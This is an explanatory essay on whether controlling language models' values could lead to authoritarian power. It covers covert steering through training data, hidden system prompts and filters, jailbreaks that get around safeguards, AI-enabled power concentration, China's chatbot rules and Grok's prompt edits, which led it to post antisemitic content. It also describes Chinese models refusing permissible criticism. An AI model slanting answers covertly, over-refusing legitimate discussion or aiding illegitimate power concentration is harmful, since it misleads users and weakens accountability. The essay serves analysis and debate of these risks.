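# Control of language models' values as a route to authoritarian power: the arguments for and against

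## Soft power, authoritarian control and how a language model gets its values

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek run on them, and people now ask these chatbots many questions that they once took to a search engine or a newspaper. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites a survey of six countries in which the share of respondents who used generative AI weekly rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. Their main use was finding information. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, dominate the supply.

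Some questions that people ask language models have no neutral answer. Whoever trains a model determines, deliberately or by default, how it describes a disputed election or a banned party. Some people therefore worry that a few companies and governments could shift what whole populations consider normal and legitimate, and that someone could use this influence to build or entrench authoritarian rule. Sceptics reply that users can switch to a competitor, and that nobody is in charge when anyone may download and alter a model. Both sides rely on words that people use loosely and on technical facts about where a model's answers come from.

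### Soft power

The American political scientist Joseph Nye first published the concept of soft power in 1990, as he recalls in *Soft power* (2021). He defines power as the ability to affect others to get the outcomes you want. In *Countering the Authoritarian Challenge*, he names three ways to do this: threats, payments, and attraction or persuasion that makes others want what you want. A government that needs a neighbour's vote at the United Nations can threaten to cut off its gas or offer it a loan. The government has soft power if the neighbour's voters admire its country and want to follow it.

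That third route depends on the audience. Nye (2004) wrote that soft power depends more than hard power on "willing interpreters and receivers", and that it often produces general goodwill rather than a specific act. It also matters less where a government can ignore public opinion. In 2003 the Turkish government could not let American troops cross its territory, because American policy had become so unpopular with the Turkish public and parliament. Authoritarian Uzbekistan granted the use of bases far more easily, since a dictator can often ignore whether his people like a foreign country. Most soft power also does not belong to governments. Nye credited much of America's to Hollywood, Harvard, Microsoft and Michael Jordan, and he allowed that firms and other private groups have soft power of their own, which may work against their government's aims.

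Language models fit this picture only partly. People who enjoy a Hollywood film know that it is American and like it anyway, but people who ask a chatbot about a foreign election may feel no attraction to the company behind it and may not know that anybody decided how the answer should lean. The company influences them through framing, which means which facts come up and which words describe them. Nye's account can include framing because it covers persuasion and agenda-setting, but it is harder to call an audience willing when the framing is hidden. For language models, soft power therefore has to mean getting others to want what you want through attraction and framing, without force or payment, which leaves open in each case how willing the audience is.

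### Authoritarian control and power concentration

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) summarises the literature, in which political scientists commonly define authoritarianism as a type of regime with limited pluralism, limited competition or an unaccountable executive. The political scientist Marlies Glasius finds that definition too blunt because it classifies whole states as authoritarian or not and explains little about what happens inside a democracy. In *Taking off the blinkers* (2018), she proposes looking instead for authoritarian *practices*, which she defines as organised patterns of action that sabotage accountability to the people an actor controls by disabling their access to information, their voice, or both. A sustained pattern of false claims on the same issue by several people in authority would qualify, but a single political lie would not.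 Her other example is Hungary's 2010 media law, which set up a government-controlled board that does not formally censor anyone but can impose ruinous fines on broadcasters.

Her definition matters for language models because a chatbot that withholds what citizens need to judge their rulers could serve an authoritarian practice even while elections continue. It would still be only one part of full authoritarian control, in which the governed cannot effectively criticise, oppose or replace those in power. Sania and colleagues list information control as one of six features of authoritarian governance, which also include a monopoly on force and the pre-emptive intimidation of opponents.

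Power concentration is a wider process that leaves important decisions to very few people, without effective checks. It can happen in a company as well as a state. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a single country, company or person holds almost all global power. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours lists biased AI advisers among the factors that could contribute to power concentration. But it also concedes, in *Extreme power concentration*, that interference with what people know and believe probably would not be enough without seizures of power or enormous wealth.

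### What it means for a model to have values

A model's values, for present purposes, are the judgements of good, bad, legitimate and important that its answers regularly express. Whether anything like belief lies behind them is a separate matter. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, turn this idea into something one can measure. They put many questions on a topic to a model, collect several answers to each, and have another model estimate how likely it is that each answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. The value of model θ on topic T is then the average

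v_θ(T) = E[ p(s | x, y, T) ], for s in {support, neutral, oppose},

where x is a question, y an answer and s a stance. Suppose the claim at issue is that country X is a democracy. A result of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) would mean that the answers mostly affirm it, with some fence-sitting and an occasional denial. A regular tilt of this kind on a contested question is a slant, and a model can also show one through what it leaves out or refuses to discuss.

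### One question, four places to change the answer

If country X holds elections that the ruling party always wins, and a user asks a language model whether X is a democracy, the model's answer depends on decisions made at four points.

The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. The model is more likely to produce the sentence "X is a democracy" if most of the text about X comes from X's official press than if most of it comes from foreign human-rights groups. Developers already filter pretraining text for quality and decency, either with lists of words and web domains or with a classifier, a smaller model that scores each document. A word list can remove text that names a massacre, and a good classifier can remove a point of view, for instance every document that doubts X's elections. Ball and Hackemann note that a model cannot produce information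 that was missing from pretraining unless post-training or the conversation supplies it.

Only the organisation that runs pretraining can intervene at this stage, and it has to pay for a training run to do so. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which is small by today's standards. Each version took 550 billion tokens (word fragments) and about 20,000 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time to train. When they added invented documents in which AI systems behave well under pressure, about 1% of the text, the model's rate of choosing the bad option in test scenarios fell from 45% to 9%. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 9% with the added documents and 34% without them. Adding such documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, so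 a provider need not start from scratch.

The reverse intervention had a much smaller effect. Documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate from 45% to 51%, and after post-training the model trained on them behaved better than the unmodified one. A small change to the training text can therefore have a lasting effect, but the direction of that effect is hard to predict. The scenarios were also about deception and power-seeking by AI systems, so they don't show that changing 1% of the text would do the same for opinions about X's elections.

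Post-training comes next, and turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions. It usually begins with example answers for the model to imitate. Then people or other models compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Some providers use written principles instead. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model critiques and revises its drafts against a list of principles, and in OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, it learns to reason over a set of policies before it answers. For the question about X, the example answers might all say that observers disagree, the people who rate answers might be told to mark down the word "authoritarian", or one line in the principles might require the model to describe each government in that government's own terms. Ball and Hackemann point out that editing such a line takes less work than gathering new ratings,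 though the provider must still train the model on it. Outsiders can also post-train an open-weight model, which is one whose provider has published the trained parameters.

The example answers used in training seem to have the most influence on a model's values. When Bhatia and colleagues trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of the training. The same starting model, trained on Alpaca, a different set of examples, barely moved towards neutrality, and its support for immigration rose by 0.15. They conclude that later training on standard preference ratings rarely changes these stances, because the preferred and rejected answers in each pair tend to express the same values. But one preference-training method raised support for climate action by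 0.27, and preference training did reshape the model when they used pairs that differed sharply in values. A provider that wants a particular answer on a topic can get it at this stage with the right data.

The third point is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider puts before every conversation and users usually never see. The instruction "Do not call X authoritarian" would be enough to change how the model describes X. Editing the prompt takes almost no skill and doesn't require retraining the model, and the change takes effect at once. The political tone of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, apparently shifted after such edits.

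Filters come last. They check the user's question or the model's answer and block prohibited content. Users can sometimes see this happen. Ball and Hackemann cite Financial Times journalists who saw the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

Ball and Hackemann rate the methods by access, computing requirements, expertise, ease and depth of change. They treat the system prompt and the filters together. The table below separates those two and adds speed and visibility, which follow from their discussion of each method.

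| Where | Who can change it | Computing cost | Speed | Depth | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Whoever runs the pretraining | Very high | Needs a new or extended training run | Fundamental | Only the answers, unless the provider publishes the data |
| Post-training | Whoever holds the parameters | Moderate to high | Needs a further round of training | Persistent | Only the answers, unless the provider publishes its methods |
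| System prompt | Whoever runs the service | Negligible | Immediate | Superficial | Only the answers, since the prompt is usually hidden |
| Filters | Whoever runs the service | Moderate | Immediate once the filter exists | Superficial | Sometimes a refusal or a vanishing answer |

"Depth" here means how hard a change is to undo. Changes from post-training can wear off under further training, and clever prompts can get around them. Depth matters when other people obtain the model's parameters and build on them. It matters less for someone who uses the official app and can't retrain the model. For that person, one hidden line in the system prompt may control the model's answers as firmly as purging the training data would.

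Changes made to a model's values during pretraining can also go undetected until after post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an attempt to instill desired values in a model from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, this model scored 52.1% on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. After both went through the same post-training, they scored 66.7% and 55.2%. An auditor who tested the model only before post-training would have found almost no sign of the change.

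### Values that someone chose and priors that nobody chose

Much of a model's slant is unintended. Cultural priors are the assumptions a model makes when the user names no culture or viewpoint, such as which holidays are normal or what the word "democracy" requires. They come largely from whatever text was plentiful in the training data.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence about such inheritance, though they measured left–right politics rather than culture. They sampled the training data of three openly documented models, chosen so that the datasets overlapped as little as possible. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated strongly with those in the data (r = 0.88), and most of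 the models already showed this match before post-training. Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation cannot prove that the text caused the stances. Still, the datasets were compiled separately from mostly English text and all lean left, so the lean more likely reflects the supply of text than a plan by the compilers.

Choices and priors can overlap. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that WildChat makes models neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model prone to cautious non-answers. If so, one company's policy shaped how models trained by others respond. Governments can also influence training data by filling the web with state media that foreign developers then collect. Once a provider discovers a convenient prior, leaving it in place is also a choice.

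Whether anyone chose a model's slant matters because power, in Nye's sense, means getting the outcomes one wants. A slant that nobody chose may still favour one country's way of seeing things and harm people who see them differently, but nobody is directing it. A model's slant therefore doesn't prove by itself that somebody controls the model.

### Who holds the influence

Where somebody does steer, it matters who that is and whom they are trying to reach.

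A government can shape what models tell its own people. Ball and Hackemann observe that states seldom build the leading models and mostly work through providers, since they can write laws about what models may say and ban the alternatives. China's 2023 rules, which require generated content to reflect "socialist core values", are the standard example. This is soft power over citizens, who feel no threat when they read an answer, but it relies on threats to the company that trained the model and to anyone who would offer a different one.

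A government has no such laws over foreigners, so its models must win them through price, quality or appeal. In remarks that appear in Gardels's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compares models to Hollywood storytelling. He says a model's answer about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 will reflect the values of the country it comes from. This is close to Nye's original idea of soft power and has the same weakness, since foreigners can usually choose another model.

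The companies that provide models have the most direct access to all four points in the table, and a single owner with strong opinions can act on them without passing a law or winning a vote. Company and state influence can merge. Ball and Hackemann suggest that a provider might apply the strictest government's rules to all its users to save the cost of separate regional versions.

Only the first of these holders already governs the people it influences. A foreign state or a software company cannot cancel those people's elections, so slanted answers from its model can lead to authoritarian control only through someone who holds office in the users' own country or is trying to.

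## The argument that controlling models can lead to authoritarian rule

A chatbot's refusal to discuss a massacre shows that somebody wanted to hide it, but not that the attempt worked on anyone or helped a government stay in power. The argument that slanted answers can lead to authoritarian rule depends on a series of further claims, and the writers who worry about this each argue for a few of them. The list below puts the claims in an order that none of these writers uses.

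1. Someone can set a model's values (control).
2. The model's answers then differ from what people would otherwise read (distinct slant).
3. Many people rely on the model (reliance).
4. Its answers move their views (persuasion).
5. They have no alternative, or they have one and do not use it (lack of alternatives).
6. Critics of whoever controls the model can no longer coordinate.
7. The courts, journalists, legislatures and elections that could restrain the controller weaken.
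8. The controller uses the power gained so far to keep hold of both the model and the government, so the position reinforces itself.

If premises 1 to 5 hold, controlling a model gives soft power over a population. If premises 6 to 8 also hold, that soft power leads to authoritarian control.

Each of the five conditions can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and a weak one limits the effect of the others. Suppose 40% of voters ask a chatbot about an election, and its slant changes the vote of one in twenty of them. That changes 2% of votes, which could decide a close election but would not prevent the next one from being held. If other popular chatbots lean the opposite way, the net effect may be close to zero. If state television already broadcasts the same views to everyone, the slanted model adds little, except that people lose a possible source of other views.

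The case for competition between providers and the AI researcher Yann LeCun's case for a diversity of open models are both arguments against premise 5. But premise 5 can hold even when alternatives are easily available, because a user who sees nothing wrong with an answer has no reason to look for another.

### Safety training in a censor's hands

Ball and Hackemann defend premise 1. Their argument concerns alignment, the work of making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. This definition doesn't specify whose intentions and values. A provider that trains a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions can use the same method, with different examples, to train it to refuse questions about a massacre. And when researchers make refusals harder to get around, they hinder dissidents as well as terrorists. Ball and Hackemann therefore call alignment a dual-use technology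 and compare it to nuclear physics.

They count training as misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or contest the decision. Not every disputed content rule qualifies, because societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins.

Someone who accepts all this might want alignment research to stop, a view that Ball and Hackemann consider. On this view, Microsoft does not check Word documents for radical pamphlets, so perhaps nobody should check what adults ask a chatbot. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, could even help protect freedom, much as virtual private networks let people in repressive countries reach blocked websites. Ball and Hackemann reply that poorly aligned chatbots have already been linked to reported suicides, that criminals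 would benefit, and that the stakes rise as AI systems act with less supervision. These are good reasons to accept the danger of censorship, but they don't reduce it. Jailbreaks don't reduce it much either, because only people who already suspect that a model is hiding something will try one.

Peter and Devlin argue in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that, even without a censor, current alignment methods centralise control over knowledge in institutions that were already influential, because these methods mostly reflect the preferences of a narrow group.

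### Hegemony without a censor

Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar at the University of Massachusetts, doubts that owners have as much control as premise 1 suggests, but is worried anyway. *Gramsci's Nightmare* (Zuckerman, 2025) starts from Antonio Gramsci, the Italian communist leader whom Mussolini's government imprisoned in 1926. Gramsci wanted to know why workers' revolts had led to a revolution in Russia but to fascism in Italy. He concluded that schools, newspapers and churches had taught Italians to see the existing order as common sense, so few of them could imagine replacing it. He called this cultural hegemony. Police and money mattered too, but a ruling class needs them less often when its values pass for common sense.

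Zuckerman thinks language models automate this. They learn from web text written mostly by people in rich Western countries, and they present that group's assumptions as ordinary knowledge. People publish the models' output, developers train the next models on it, and the assumptions become harder to dislodge with each round. His example is Meta's hate-speech detector, which relies on a model that is weaker in languages with little online text. If the detector wrongly removes certain posts in Burmese, those posts will be missing from the data used to train its successors.

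Nobody has to plan any of this, and Zuckerman also thinks that planning it is hard. His evidence is Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. He cites a preprint in which Grok agreed with four other models on nearly every factual claim tested, despite Musk's complaints about its politics. Musk's programmers had to rewrite the system prompt to get the answers he wanted, and in May 2025 this led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Zuckerman infers that subtler methods must have failed. But he is guessing about what xAI's engineers tried, and Bhatia and colleagues found that example answers could shift a small model's stance on a single topic quite easily.

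Both can be true if a model's general outlook is hard to change but its answers on a chosen topic are not. An authoritarian government could get what it needs by controlling answers on a few topics, such as its last election, its leader's wealth and any current protests, without changing the model's views on climate change.

The economist Tyler Cowen sees the same inheritance in language models as Zuckerman does, but welcomes it. In Marginal Revolution's *Will American soft power triumph through AI?*, excerpted from an April 2025 column, he calls the spread of American intellectual habits through AI "one of the biggest soft power victories in all of world history". He argues that the leading models share Western ideas about rationality, objectivity and what counts as winning an argument because they learned mostly from Western text and Californian companies shaped them. He says this is true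 of Chinese models too, because DeepSeek's developers probably trained their model on the output of OpenAI's. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) later tested the claim and reports that American values persist in Chinese models. Cowen expects these intellectual habits to influence China's service sector, its government and eventually the Communist Party.

If Cowen is right, models can influence hundreds of millions of people without helping anyone to rule them, so premises 2 to 5 can hold on that scale without leading to anything close to authoritarian control. A shared Western style of reasoning doesn't give American officials the power to remove Chinese ones, and people who learn to ask for evidence may be harder to govern by decree. But Cowen sets aside questions about Chinese politics, where he accepts that the models differ, and those are the few topics that matter most to the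 Chinese government.

### Hadshar's three routes to concentrated power

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, wrote the profile of extreme power concentration that 80,000 Hours first published in April 2025. She is mainly concerned with future AI that could replace most human labour. She describes three ways a small group might use it to take over the important decisions.

One route to authoritarian rule is a power grab. A head of state might have military AI systems trained to obey him personally instead of the law, and then use them to stay in office. Another is economic. If AI companies came to provide most of a government's revenue, the government would have less reason to look after citizens whose work it no longer taxed. The third is epistemic interference, in which most people lose the ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests.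 Hadshar includes slanted models here, which she calls "biased AI advisors", along with secrecy, the speed of change and targeted persuasion campaigns. The bias could be deliberate or result from careless training.

Hadshar expects the routes to reinforce one another. Whoever seizes a government or a leading company can use it to get rich and to control what people hear. Concentrated wealth buys political influence, which makes a seizure easier. People who can't tell what is going on are less able to stop either. The 80,000 Hours profile illustrates this with an invented scenario. A company called Apex AI holds three of the nine seats on the council that runs American AI development, and it also supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict that China will overtake the United States. Citizens ask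 their own AI advisers, most of which come from the two merging companies, and hear that the merger is in the national interest, and the proposal is quietly dropped.

In this story, biased advice succeeds because Apex already has seats on the council and because both officials and voters depend on its models. Without those advantages, biasing the citizens' chatbots would be one more lobbying effort. This fits Hadshar's view that epistemic interference alone probably wouldn't produce extreme concentration of power.

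Hadshar also gives reasons why power might stay distributed. AI may be only modestly persuasive. Automating AI research may not give any developer a lasting lead. People who suspect that AI systems won't reliably obey them may hesitate to deploy them widely or rely on them in a coup. And voters, the press, civil society and existing elites will fight to keep the power they have, so ordinary regulation might be enough. She adds that this last defence requires these groups to be able to tell what is going on. Epistemic interference would undermine that ability, so the defence is least dependable when the threat is a slanted source of information.

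In *New 80k problem profile*, the note announcing the piece, Hadshar writes that she found "surprisingly little analysis" of how epistemic interference would happen concretely or how much it would matter. She suspects that epistemic interference could have an early point of no return, because people who can't make sense of events will also lose later contests. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she says that if AI stopped improving today, she would worry about moderate concentration of power but not much about extreme concentration.

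### From influence to rule

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a complete argument has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail, because concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment. Premises 6 to 8 are meant to explain this, but the evidence for them comes mostly from older media.

Premise 6 is about coordination. Unhappy citizens threaten a government only when they act together, and there is evidence that censors know this. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could remove those they objected to. They concluded that the censors were trying to stop posts that might lead to collective action, whether or not the posts criticised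 the government. *Dilemma of Criticism* also describes a rival explanation, that the Communist Party mainly bans news that threatens its legitimacy.

If King and colleagues are right, a government could let a model criticise local officials and have it refuse only to explain where a protest is or how to organise a strike. Chatbots may also hinder coordination more than newspapers do, because newspaper readers know that others have read the same story, while each chatbot user gets a private answer and can't see what anyone else was told. A critic who reads in a chatbot's answer that most people are content has no easy way to check. This is plausible, but nobody in this debate has shown that these private answers keep people from protesting.

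Models can also affect coordination through the work they agree to do. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models with requests for help gaining or removing power. The models refused 3.1% of requests when the user gained power at nobody's expense, 14.5% when someone else lost power and the user gained none, and 23.6% when the user took power from someone else. They refused 41.3% of requests to take power from a whole society and 13.8% of requests to take it from an individual. Providers such as Anthropic say that their models should not help to concentrate power illegitimately, and these refusals are a modest check against that. A provider under pressure could train a model to refuse the opposition and help the ruling party. The tests used single messages and did not measure whether the help would have worked.

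For premise 7, the general public may matter less than a few professions. Hadshar says in the 80,000 Hours interview that she thinks more about how journalists and Supreme Court justices will get their information in ten or twenty years. She doesn't expect the United States to abolish voting, but she imagines a future in which parties use biased AI systems to help choose their candidates, voters pick whoever offers the best handouts, and a small group decides everything else.

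Rulers have used control of information to hold power without AI. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) argues that dictatorships based on mass repression have largely given way to ones that manipulate information. The newer rulers persuade the public that they are competent, and they buy off or censor the informed minority. The paper notes that many of them were elected and kept up the appearance of democracy while undermining its institutions. This work shows that control of information can help an elected leader escape accountability, but it doesn't show that controlling a chatbot would be as effective as controlling a television station.

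*Polarization by Design* (2025) formalizes this worry in an economic model where an elite needs public support for its policies but does not know which policies it will want later. Opinions change slowly and changing them costs money, so the elite has to start shaping them in advance. When persuasion was expensive, even powerful governments had to accept public opinion more or less as it was, but as AI makes persuasion cheaper, the elite can choose public opinion.

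The model predicts that the elite will polarise the public rather than seek unanimous support, and will do so faster as the costs of shaping opinion fall. When the public is evenly divided, the elite can presumably shift the majority more easily if its aims change. A successful manipulator might therefore leave half the country opposed to any given policy. This is very different from mass indoctrination, though a divided public may also find it harder to unite against its rulers. The model describes manipulation within a working democracy, where public support still decides which policies win, and doesn't show how that democracy would end.

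Premise 8 has some support from research on feedback loops. According to *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and learn from the result, which entrenches what people already thought. The study simulated this loop and also found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT versions. The timing fits the hypothesis, but a new version can also attract different users or uses. Making a population's beliefs more uniform also does not necessarily make people loyal to anyone.

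Deliberate entrenchment takes less theory to explain. A government that holds power partly because of a slanted model has a strong reason to ban competing models and reward the provider. Hadshar expects such entrenchment to become much harder to reverse if AI systems take over most work and most soldiering, because strikes and uprisings would then lose their force. AI systems would need capabilities far beyond answering questions about politics to do this.

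### Attraction is not control

People can absorb a model's assumptions and still vote against whoever runs it. They may also distrust the model. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that most ChatGPT users would not expect it to be impartial about OpenAI. She also cited a study co-written by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, which found that most people still get their news from trusted mainstream sources and are harder to fool than many fear.

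Hadshar replied that one could ask the same about the internet, where people believe a lot of what they read because they have developed habits about what to trust. She expects AI systems to become intermediaries between people and the world because nobody will be able to keep up without them. She concedes that crude propaganda might drive users away, but she worries more about a slant mild enough that they stay. These are forecasts, which can be checked against the share of people who come to rely on chatbots for news.

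Evidence suggests that suspicion of a model's owner gives people little protection against its persuasion. In an experiment reported in *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), participants changed their attitudes at similar rates whether they believed they were debating an American or a Chinese system. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) adds that persuasive AI could give leverage to the companies that build it even if every political party had equal access. But it notes that AI seems to persuade by supplying a lot of information, so an accurate model could leave citizens better informed than human campaigners would.

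These findings make premise 4 more credible, but they don't answer the objection for foreign states and private companies, which hold no office in the users' country. The objection is weaker for a government that slants the models its own citizens use, because that government only needs voters not to remove it.

### Governments already have bans and police

Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government can censor AI by banning the models it dislikes, without interfering with anyone's training methods. Western models, for example, are not available in China. One might conclude that slanted models add nothing to a dictator's existing tools.

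Guriev and Treisman's findings suggest why a ruler would still want to control models. Bans and arrests are visible and damage the reputation for competence that newer autocrats depend on. When a chatbot leaves a corruption scandal out of an answer, there is no jailed critic or blocked page to draw attention to the omission. Sania and colleagues write that AI does not originate authoritarian practices, but it can extend their reach, reduce their cost and obscure who is accountable. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (2026) compares current attempts to capture chatbots with earlier media capture, in which governments got outlets to suppress news that would hurt them.

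A government can also combine bans with slanted models. Banning foreign models makes premise 5 true, and the approved model then replaces them. Control of models is probably convenient but not essential for a state that already jails its critics. An elected leader who can't yet close newspapers or arrest opponents has more to gain from it, if he can get a provider to cooperate.

### Courts, constitutions and private owners

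In a liberal democracy, someone who controls language models may not be able to use them to gain authoritarian power. Independent courts enforce rights to free speech and equality, and the European Union's Digital Services Act and AI Act outlaw some practices that could manipulate public opinion. Ball and Hackemann accept this as a serious objection, but answer that it depends on a strong rule of law and a state that is able and willing to check what models do, including foreign ones. Many countries have no comparable legislation. They also cite research finding that the average level of liberal democracy has fallen to its 1985 level.

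Whether courts would stop the process depends heavily on timing. While judges are independent, they can strike down an order to slant a model. If a government has already filled the courts with its supporters, the objection that courts would intervene fails, but in that case most of the damage came from something other than control of a model. The argument from model control is most plausible between these two stages, when institutions are weakening and public opinion still determines how far a leader dares to go.

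American law has another gap, because the First Amendment, which protects free speech, might to some extent protect a private owner who manipulates a model. Ball and Hackemann think the Constitution would probably prevent the government from censoring models or compelling them to express its views. So a court would probably strike down a president's order that a company make its chatbot praise him, but it might allow the company's owner to do the same thing unasked, in the hope of government contracts or lighter regulation.

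Governments and private owners have shared control of a medium before. Peter (2025), in *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power*, writes that sixteenth-century governments responded to the printing press by licensing printers. In England this gave a London guild a near-monopoly for almost two centuries. An American court would be unlikely to allow such a licence today, but if a model's owner voluntarily did a president a favour, there would be no formal document for a court to strike down.

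## Cases in which governments and owners set a model's politics

China controls chatbots through published rules, rather than through favours that a company's owner does for a president. It is the most thorough known case of premise 1, that someone can set a model's values. The other well-documented cases are Grok, whose owner has strong political opinions, and the American government's rules for buying language models.

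### China's rules for chatbots

In July 2023 seven Chinese government bodies, including the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Under Article 4, anyone who provides or uses these services must uphold the "Core Socialist Values". The article also prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Under Article 7, providers must make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. The Measures do not specify what a provider should do when an accurate answer harms the nation's image.

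The Measures apply only to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, so they don't stop a university from using an uncensored model internally. The first draft, from April 2023, was stricter. According to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, it would have put every model through a government safety review and imposed fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. It would also have required companies to meet its goals in every case, whereas the final version requires them to take effective measures towards those goals.

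Companies steer their own models, and the Measures give officials several ways to make them do so. A company is responsible for its chatbot's output as the producer of that content. If it discovers illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model by means such as further training, and report to the authorities. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and what rules its labellers followed. If a company refuses to make corrections, officials can order it to suspend its service. Foreign services that break the rules face "technical measures", which presumably means blocking. The same rules therefore support premise 5 as well as premise 1.

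None of this defines a core socialist value precisely enough to train a model on, but the test questions come closer. Ball and Hackemann, drawing on reports from 2024, write that the internet regulator requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to check whether a model gives "safe" answers, and another 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline. About half of the prompts it must decline concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A company can keep training its model until it passes, without the regulator needing to know how.

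Companies also steer models before training, by using keyword lists to remove problematic text from the training data. The *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training Chinese models. In 2023 the authorities blocked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions on Taiwan. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found that Chinese models refuse the same political request more often when it concerns China than when it concerns another country. General caution would not explain this difference. Still, Chinese and American models also differ in their training data and design, so Liu and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect of Chinese law alone.

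A chatbot might end up stricter than the state's own censors. The Chinese government has reasons to tolerate some criticism, because it reveals corruption and local grievances. A company has no use for that information and risks punishment if its model produces something prohibited, so refusing too much is safer. The Chinese models did refuse to produce some criticism that would not have helped anyone organise a protest. A government that wanted models to permit complaints and block only coordination might therefore struggle to get private companies to comply.

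The government published the duty itself, and anyone with an account can provoke a refusal. The question banks and enforcement are less visible. The Measures list what officials may do to a disobedient company, but officials have little occasion to use those powers against a company whose model already refuses more than it has to.

The policy remains in place. Its effects can reach beyond China because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a restriction trained into a model's parameters is present in every copy of the model.

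### Grok and its owner

Elon Musk can change Grok without a law because he owns the company that makes it. Ball and Hackemann note that he announced he would "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders. Outsiders know more about how Grok is steered than about how most chatbots are, largely because the steering has often gone wrong in public.

In February 2025 Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change, and that it gave the same explanation for Grok's "white genocide" answers three months later. Those answers followed a 14 May edit to the system prompt of the Grok account on X, Musk's social network. xAI said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that the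 edit had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and had violated its internal policies.

Zuckerman attributes the episode to Musk's programmers, but it is not clear who ordered the edit. According to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, the company did not name the person or say how the model had changed. Grok produced a supposed copy of the instruction, which required it to accept the narrative of white genocide as real and to include this view even in unrelated answers. Its wording is consistent with what users saw, but language models often invent such details. Grok also questioned the Holocaust's death toll around this time, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the same edit was responsible.

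xAI reversed the edit and promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also promised to stop employees from changing them without a review, and to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock.

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added an instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, could report the change because xAI had begun publishing Grok's prompts. By 8 July Grok was posting antisemitic comments, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI removed the instruction that day, and it had covered only claims that were "well substantiated".

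Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI's apology later that week blamed "deprecated code" that had left Grok susceptible to posts by X users, including extremist ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* adds that xAI faulted the system prompt, not the underlying model, and said an outdated instruction had slipped in. Yet reporters had seen the line about political incorrectness appear only days before. Both accounts could be true if an update restored old text. xAI presumably did not want its chatbot to praise Hitler, so the episode suggests that a system prompt is a crude tool whose effects the person editing it may not be able to predict.

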